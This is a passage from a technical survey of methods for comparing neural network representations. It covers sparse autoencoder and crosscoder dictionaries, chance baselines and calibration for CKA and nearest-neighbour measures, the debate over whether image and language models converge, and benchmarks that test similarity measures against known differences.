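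This works only if training finds the right dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They gave both the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the entries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the directions dⱼ and once using the weights that detect each entry. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their entries. For a layer of Llama 3 8B and dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%.

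Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words.

Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, but rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders trained with a penalty on the strengths than for TopK ones. Earlier studies had reported that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their entries, perhaps because those dictionaries were smaller and used the penalty. One of these studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), concluded that its training runs were robust to the random seed.

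Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same network shared only 42% of their entries, so a 42% overlap between dictionaries for two different networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

Entries missing from a second dictionary may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. Stable entries contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

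Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable entries can together reflect a low-dimensional subspace that every dictionary covers but divides differently, so they aren't just noise. Suppose a network uses a whole plane of activation space and no direction within it is special. One dictionary might cover the plane with entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with entries at 60, 180 and 300. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane, but no entry in the first has a cosine above 0.5 with an entry in the second. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, none of the entries would match, while a comparison of subspaces would show a perfect match.

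### The size of the dictionary

A researcher also has to choose how many entries a dictionary should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach one complete list of basic features. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for a layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

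"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether inserting entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improves the reconstruction of a model's activations. If it does, the entry supplies something the smaller dictionary missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the entry duplicates information already there and can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in the smaller dictionary tended to help, and more similar ones tended to hurt. Both kinds were common, and the entries that helped show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

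Larger dictionaries have a different drawback. They can combine separate features into one entry, because this makes descriptions sparser. Suppose pictures vary in colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. With nine entries, it can have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single entry, but it then no longer separates colour from shape. Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people.

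If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue square" entry correlates at only 0.5 with the "blue" entry. A researcher who used six entries for one network and nine for its exact copy would therefore find no strong match between individual entries. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend choosing one to suit the task.

### Matching dictionaries across language models

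Different dictionaries might still arrange their entries in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such agreement between language models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the strengths of all dictionary entries.
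2. Pair each entry from one model with the entry from the other whose strengths correlate best with its own.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activate them most, and pairs in which several entries have the same partner.
4. Compare the directions dⱼ of the remaining entries, using SVCCA and RSA with one row per entry instead of one row per input.

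For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same dictionary entries. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The high SVCCA score means that a linear map can bring important directions into agreement, while the low RSA score means that the distances between entries agree only weakly.

Entries about one topic also had similar arrangements in different models. These are SVCCA scores for one pair of layers in the two smallest Pythia models and one pair in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, with the average for random pairings in brackets:

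| Topic | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All but the countries result for Gemma were statistically significant.

The random pairings show that the scores don't come merely from comparing two large sets of directions. But the filtering usually kept only about 20% of the pairs, the ones most likely to agree, so the results support a claim only about that part of the dictionary. Lan and colleagues say that a notable fraction of features is specific to each dictionary. The closely related models Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.3, with 7% of pairs left after filtering. Their dictionaries also differed in size and type, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

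### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they called a preliminary note. Each entry j has a single strength fⱼ(x), computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction for each model:

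base model: h(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

chat model: h′(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ + b′

The chat model here is the base model after further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. If an entry is useful for both models, both of its directions should be long. If dⱼ shrinks to zero, the entry appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers measure this with

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

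A value of 0 means only the base model uses the entry, a value of 1 means only the chat model uses it, and values near 0.5 mean the two models share it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways that the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder training loss can make shared features look exclusive to the chat model. The penalty is proportional to fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

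The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, which would give a Δ of 0.80. If training minimises (c − d)² + 0.8d, where c is the true contribution and d the learned one, it shrinks each contribution by 0.4. The learned contributions are then 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so Δ becomes 1 even though the base model represents the concept.

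The other is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one entry that has a direction of length 1 for each model, or with two entries that each serve one model. At the same strength, the penalty is identical in both cases, but with two entries, one looks exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1.

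To measure how common these errors were, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 entries had a Δ of at least 0.9 and so counted as exclusive to the chat model. For each of these entries, they calculated the multiple of its chat direction that best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best explained the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally.

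They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. In the missed part, the ratio reached about 0.5 for some entries, which indicates shrinkage. In the reconstructed part, many supposedly exclusive entries had ratios as high as those of shared ones, which indicates decoupling. Most of the 3,176 entries had at least one of these problems.

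Replacing the penalty with a BatchTopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of texts, largely removed the problems. The rule doesn't shrink directions, and it discourages splitting a shared concept between two entries because that uses two of the limited places. It produced fewer entries that looked exclusive to the chat model, but more that were actually exclusive to it, including entries for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

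The reverse mistake is to treat a feature as shared because its directions have equal lengths. *fmxcoders*, a paper on crosscoders that join the layers of a single model, reports features whose direction lengths were spread evenly over the layers although only one or two layers drove them.

### Describing representations in words

People usually give a dictionary entry its meaning by labeling it after training. Comparing networks through named concepts makes these labels part of the method and produces a list of what two networks share instead of a single score. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) applied this approach to image models. According to Lan and colleagues, it found some concepts that different models share and others unique to one model.

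In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a brain's representation is preserved when it is described in words. They studied 438 macaque neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later one. Each neuron had a "digital twin", a network that predicts its response to any image. From 1.2 million images, they selected the 15 that the twin predicted would activate the neuron most. A language model captioned these images and condensed the captions into a short description of what the neuron prefers, such as glossy, eye-like shapes.

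An image generator then generated images from the descriptions. After adjustments to position, size and angle, the best image drove 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their predicted responses to natural images. Random images with the same adjustments did so for 8.8%. The figures for V1 were almost identical. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked nearly as well in V4 but much less well in V1, where 56.6% of the neurons tested fell below the 5th percentile, compared with 23.5% for random images.

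A set of good individual descriptions need not preserve the relations between neurons, so Lad and colleagues tested those with RSA. They calculated how similar every pair of neurons was in its responses, and again in descriptions of the neurons' preferred images. These are the correlations with the similarities in the original responses:

| Description of each neuron | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred images, as encoded by an image model | 0.52 | 0.62 |
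| Captions of those images, as encoded by a language model | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short description, as encoded by a language model | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| New pictures drawn from the description, as encoded by an image model | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to the new pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

With the neurons' labels shuffled, 95% of the correlations were below 0.02 in V4 and about 0.03 in V1, so even 0.23 is far above chance. Condensing the captions into a short description did not lower the correlation in V4, but more than halved it in V1. V1 neurons respond to the exact angle and spacing of edges, which are hard to describe briefly. The digital twins predicted all the responses, so the results still need testing on real neurons.

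The new pictures matched the neural responses better than the descriptions did, although the descriptions were the image generator's only information about each neuron. The descriptions must therefore have contained more of the structure than RSA could find in the language model's encoding of them, so some of the structure that seems to be lost in words is lost when the model encodes those words as numbers.

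## What counts as a high score: chance baselines and the dispute over convergence

In Lad and colleagues' study, a correlation of 0.23 was far above chance, but other measures have a much higher baseline. Two wide layers of noise can have a linear CKA of 0.8, so a score of 0.8 for two trained networks may be very weak evidence that they share a representation.

### Why unrelated networks score above zero

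Suppose two networks with d units each respond to N inputs with independent random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is then a sum of N products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages zero. But CKA's numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squared entries, which can't cancel out because none is negative. Each squared entry averages about N, and there are d² of them, so the numerator is about d²N.

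For the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about N, whose squares add up to dN². Its roughly d² other entries have an average square of N, which adds d²N. The total is dN(N + d), and it is the same for Y. Therefore

CKA ≈ d²N / (dN(N + d)) = d/(N + d)

| Units in each layer | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
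| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Random points in a space with many dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Each network's table of inner products therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. The two tables agree because they share this pattern.

Width also inflates the score of networks that do share something. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, with a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of such networks approaches 1 as they get wider, however weakly they are related. In their example, the calculation above gives a score of about (Nc + d)/(N + d), where c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. If c is 0.25, the score is 0.63 when d equals N and 0.92 when d is eight times N.

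Real units are correlated, so the width of a layer usually overstates the problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs:

√(R_A R_B) / (N − 1)

R is the effective dimension from Davari and colleagues' formula for outliers. If two layers of 4,096 units each have an effective dimension of 50 on 1,024 inputs, their chance score is 0.05, far below the 0.80 for random numbers.

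In the toy pair, R is 2 for A and 1.02 for B, so the average CKA over shuffles is 0.48. A third of all shuffles give 0.71, the same score as the correct pairing. With only four inputs, then, a CKA of 0.71 is no evidence that A and B are related, even though one is a stretched copy of the other.

The baseline for mKNN is simpler and does not depend on width or effective dimension. Each input has N − 1 possible neighbours, and an unrelated network's k nearest neighbours are a random selection from them. Each neighbour in the first network's list therefore has a k/(N − 1) chance of being in the second's, which is also the average overlap. For k = 10 and N = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

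### Debiased CKA

The RSA correlation averages exactly zero when one network's inputs are shuffled, because it leaves out each input's distance to itself and subtracts the average distance. Debiased CKA makes a similar correction to inner products. Let K and L be the two networks' tables of inner products with the diagonals set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. Then compute

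H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢkᵢ)(Σᵢlᵢ)/((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2Σᵢkᵢlᵢ/(N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

The first term measures how well the tables agree, and the other two centre them. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). Under shuffling, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(N(N − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Individual values can be slightly negative.

Kornblith and colleagues included this debiased version in an update of their 2019 paper, but many researchers kept using the original. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much the choice matters for brain recordings, which often have far more measurement channels than there are images. They first compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. For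 two matrices with N rows each and p and q columns, the original CKA's chance score is roughly √(p/(N + p) × q/(N + q)). Here that score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as columns are added, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA increased from the early to the late layers of both networks, but it increased in the same way when they shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the late layers were more brain-like. Correctly matched data scored slightly higher than shuffled data for fMRI and no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA showed a small agreement for fMRI and none for MEG.

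### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 such pairs. If the scores for unrelated models were independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 384 would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gap is smaller, but it still grows with the number of pairs.

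Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest CKA across pairs of layers rose with depth. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum didn't remove the effect, because the maximum still selects the pair that scored highest by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so inflation from width and depth can make them look more alike.

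### Null calibration

Their remedy, null calibration, works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score to be reported, s. If this is the highest score over all pairs of layers, the search for the maximum is part of the computation.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's inputs, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the reported score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
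3. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order. For a 5% significance level, the threshold c is the 191st of the 201, counting from the lowest.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. In a hypothetical example, a narrow pair of models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a wide pair scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the wide pair's apparent lead disappears.

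If the two models are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video aren't, so a researcher would have to shuffle whole videos or shuffle frames only within each video.

Scoring higher than unrelated representations is also a very low standard. Cui and colleagues found that two networks with random weights can resemble each other because both preserve the pixel similarities between their input images. Shuffling destroys this resemblance too, so calibration doesn't subtract it. A positive calibrated score means that the networks share something about the inputs, but they may not have learned it.

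### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, more capable networks come closer to one shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. In their main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pairing of a language model with an image model, they computed mKNN with k = 10 and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with image models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that CKA showed only a weak trend.

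In the idealised version of the hypothesis, all models agree on every distance between inputs. An increase in mKNN cannot establish this, because it shows only that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 image models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

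| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (CKA restricted to shared neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The 0.86 correlation for raw CKA is consistent with Huh and colleagues' weak trend, because a correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how much.

CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It follows from the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances also agree on which inputs are neighbours, but it could be true even if the Platonic hypothesis is false.

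A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero. Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence of global convergence, and acknowledge that this doesn't prove there is none.

### When calibration creates the trend

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, argues that the CKA trend may disappear because the calibration is applied to the maximum score across layers. CKA's chance score depends on the effective dimension, which varies from layer to layer. The maximum after shuffling therefore tends to come from the layers with the highest chance scores, even if the real maximum comes from other layers.

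A made-up example shows what can go wrong. To keep it simple, the threshold equals the average chance score.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the best pair of layers | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance score of that pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance score of any pair | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated score, layers chosen in advance | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Calibrated score of the maximum | 0.22 | 0.14 |

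The larger model agrees better with the image model at the relevant layers, but an unrelated layer raises the larger model's threshold so much that it gets the lower score. This can't happen with mKNN, whose chance score is the same for all layers, or with debiased CKA, whose chance score is always zero.

In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The individual models' effective dimensions were enough to predict the drop. When the comparison used a layer fixed in advance, either the language model's middle or final layer, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend.

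Calibrating the maximum is still a valid test of whether two models agree better than chance anywhere. It is less suitable for measuring how agreement changes with model size, because the threshold also changes with size. It therefore remains open whether models converge in their global geometry, and Gröger and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against convergence than the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 suggests.

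### Relations and distances

Another objection is that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances as long as the neighbours stay the same, while CKA is global and depends on the size of the inner products. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances, and by making both this measure and mKNN sensitive to distance step by step.

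Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The tree comes from going through all pairs of inputs, from the closest to the farthest, and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. For N inputs this gives N − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

To add distances, You and colleagues divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile, then give each shared neighbour or link the weight

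exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its distances in the two models and τ is the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01.

They tested the same kinds of models as Gröger and colleagues, again in 204 pairs, and calibrated the maximum over layers. All pairs agreed better than chance on both neighbours and trees, and agreement on both generally rose with model size. This is how much of the agreement remained once distances counted:

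| Tolerance τ | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A lower tolerance has to lower the scores, because it reduces the weight of every imperfect match. More informatively, agreement also rose less with model size as the tolerance fell. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations, both local and global, and much less on distances. Local and global agreement differed clearly only at the strictest tolerances. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still had significant agreement on neighbours, compared with 40.2% on trees.

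*From Plato to Aristotle* shows that two models can end up with the same relations but different distances just because they had different training objectives. The proof concerns a simplified setting in which two models learn which inputs tend to occur together, using two common versions of contrastive learning. With enough data, if the first model places two inputs at a squared distance D, the second places them at

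2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. This function always increases with D, so both models have the same neighbours and spanning trees, but it compresses long distances. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so the second is about twice the first instead of four times. CKA stays below 1 however much data the models get, although both have learned the same relation between inputs.

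The evidence for global relations is less secure, because a spanning tree contains many purely local links. The tree always links an input to its nearest neighbour, because that link is considered before any other link to the input, when the input is still unconnected. At most two inputs can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. On the vision–language pairs that *From Plato to Aristotle* examines, nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that two models share.

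The tree score from You and colleagues therefore mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1, which helps explain its 0.968 correlation with their mKNN scores. Only the remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, could show global agreement. Models share more of these links than chance would predict, but larger models have not been shown to share more than smaller ones. You and colleagues would need to find that increase to claim that global relations converge.

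### Larger test sets

How local a nearest-neighbour comparison is depends on the number of inputs. With 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection, and the tenth may not resemble it at all. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections of up to 15 million image–caption pairs.

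For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores for 15 million pairs are still above chance, which is below 0.000001, but they are very low in absolute terms. The score was stable when k always covered the closest 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest one.

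The trend with capability changed in the same way. With a million pairs, stronger language models still agreed better with DINOv2 at k = 10,000, but no longer did at k = 10. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share only coarse structure, such as broad categories. They consider the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call "local" to be coarse too.

*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues make the same point. Scale can't be the full explanation, because two language models or two image models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. At that scale, models of the same kind match on details where image and language models differ.

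Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues therefore wrote longer captions for ImageNet photographs, but agreement between image and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between image models under CKA, but only 51–58% under RSA. The few high-variance directions that dominate CKA were the ones the models shared. RSA between image and language models was 0.75 with only the top three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them.

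They also used the original 1,024 pairs to test whether the original trend predicts the results for newer language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to the models' training task of predicting text. The saturation appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet tested what happens when image and language models improve together.

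### Directions between inputs

Shang and colleagues defend convergence using the cosine between two models' steps from one input to another, a measure they also tested on artificial data. They compared 44 image and language models on captioned photographs. They also compared concepts, representing each by the average activations for a category such as "dog". The table gives average cosines, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

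| Models compared | Positions of inputs | Steps between inputs | Steps between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Language and language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Image and language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

For networks with random weights, the cosine between steps was near zero. These networks are a better control than shuffling for testing whether agreement comes from training, because they preserve any resemblance that the architecture or the inputs create. Agreement on steps also increased with model size. DINO, which was trained without captions, agreed with Llama about as well as CLIP did, at 0.31, so training on captions doesn't explain the result.

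Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the inputs' positions. This contrast depends on their adding each model's average activation back in before comparing positions. The averages need not match across models, and they affect only the positions, because they cancel out when one position is subtracted from another to get a direction. Without the averages, the cosines for positions and directions should have been about equal, because in centred data the difference between two independently drawn inputs correlates across models just as a single input does.

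A cosine of 0.31 is an angle of about 72 degrees, so the agreement between image and language models is real but loose. It also comes from a procedure about as permissive as SVCCA. Shang and colleagues call this convergence on a shared model of reality, but their measure shows only a partly shared linear structure. They did not compute mKNN or CKA for the same models. Shang and colleagues' higher scores for concepts are what one would expect from Koepke and colleagues' results, because averaging over all the images in a category removes the differences within it, on which image and language models disagree.

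## Tests in which the right answer is known

The dispute over convergence is hard to settle partly because nobody knows how alike an image model and a language model are. To check a similarity measure, researchers need networks whose relation they know by some other means. Kornblith and colleagues trained a network more than once and assumed that layers in the same position correspond across the copies. Others have relied on differences in behaviour, on data generated by a network they chose, or on networks simple enough to analyse completely.

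A measure can give an unexpected result in such a test without being wrong. CCA gives 1.00 to the toy networks A and B because a linear map relates them, and more inputs won't change the score. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the distances between inputs are the same in both networks. Ordinary CKA's score of 0.80 for two layers of noise, however, is a poor estimate of their agreement, and it falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

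### Behaviour as the standard

Ding and colleagues judged similarity measures much as doctors judge a diagnostic test. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that other changes don't affect it. They began with two simple checks on a 12-layer version of BERT.

One test of specificity compared BERTs that differed only in the random seed used for training. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were more similar than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single BERT. Under Procrustes, the two seventh layers were more similar than two layers of a single BERT only when those layers were four or five apart.

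One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measure registered a bigger change than a new random seed would produce. A probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones was 80% accurate before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change registered | Probe accuracy by then |
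|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

So PWCCA failed the first check and CKA the second. But the first check assumes that a new seed makes no important difference, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement:

1. Collect representations that differ in layer, seed or the number of components deleted.
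2. Choose a task, and take the representation with the highest accuracy on it as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record how far its accuracy is from the reference's, and how far the measure places it from the reference.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

These are the correlations for the language models:

| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
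| Seed and layer | Matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

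Procrustes had the highest average (0.58), followed closely by CKA (0.56) and PWCCA (0.54). On image networks, CKA and Procrustes tied at about 0.30, and PWCCA could not be computed because there were too few images.

The fourth row, which reverses the result of the first check, covers 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words and differ in meaning. PWCCA predicted these differences best, using only activations for ordinary sentences, so at least some of its sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour.

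No measure worked well in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because the models' accuracies varied too little, or because two sources of random variation are harder to detect than one. Even an ideal measure wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 in these tests, because two networks can be equally accurate on one task and still differ in other ways.

Another weakness of probe accuracy, which Harding pointed out, is that it shows what information a layer contains, not what the network uses. Hayne and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, removed parts of a representation and measured the effect on both probes and the network's own performance. Every similarity measure they tested tracked the effect on probes better than the effect on performance. CKA and Procrustes did better on average than versions of CCA with a penalty against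 overfitting.

### One benchmark, 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger set of tests. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests use behaviour as the standard, correlating similarity with differences in accuracy or individual outputs.

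In the other four tests, the researchers control how the networks differ. They train groups of networks on correct or random labels, with or without an artificial shortcut that reveals the label, or with different amounts of distortion added to the training data. A measure passes if it rates networks in the same group as more alike than networks in different groups. The last test checks whether layers in one network are rated less similar the farther apart they are.

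The table gives results for four of the tests. The first figure in each cell is for ResNet18 on photographs and the second is for BERT on film reviews. The first and last columns are correlations. The middle columns show how well the measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation. Random scores would give about 0.44 in these columns with two groups of five networks, and 0.17 with five groups.

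| Measure | Differences in outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.30, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.59 | 1.00, 0.38 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.24, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.49 | 1.00, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.12, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.47 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| PWCCA | 0.13, −0.32 | 0.81, 0.27 | 0.99, 0.32 | 0.11, 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.36, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.35 | 1.00, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.96 |

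PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but is nearly useless at ordering ResNet18's. Jaccard, the variant of mKNN that divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours, is the best of these five measures at detecting shortcuts in BERT but is worse than CKA at detecting random labels.

No measure is best in all three areas. Across all six tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard is best for images, although researchers rarely use it. Procrustes is in the top half in all three, which fits its steady results in Ding and colleagues' tests.

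Small details of the calculation also matter. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in that one first scales both activation matrices to the same size. For detecting random labels in BERT, the version with scaling scores 0.49 and the version without it scores 0.86. For output differences in a graph network, the version with scaling does better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18. The overall size of the activations evidently helps in the first test and hurts in the second.

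In the ReSi shortcut test, all five measures are nearly perfect for ResNet18. The shortcuts in the test images are random, so networks that rely on them respond differently from networks that don't. Dujmović and colleagues' planted pixel led RSA to the wrong answer only on test images in which the pixel still matched the category.

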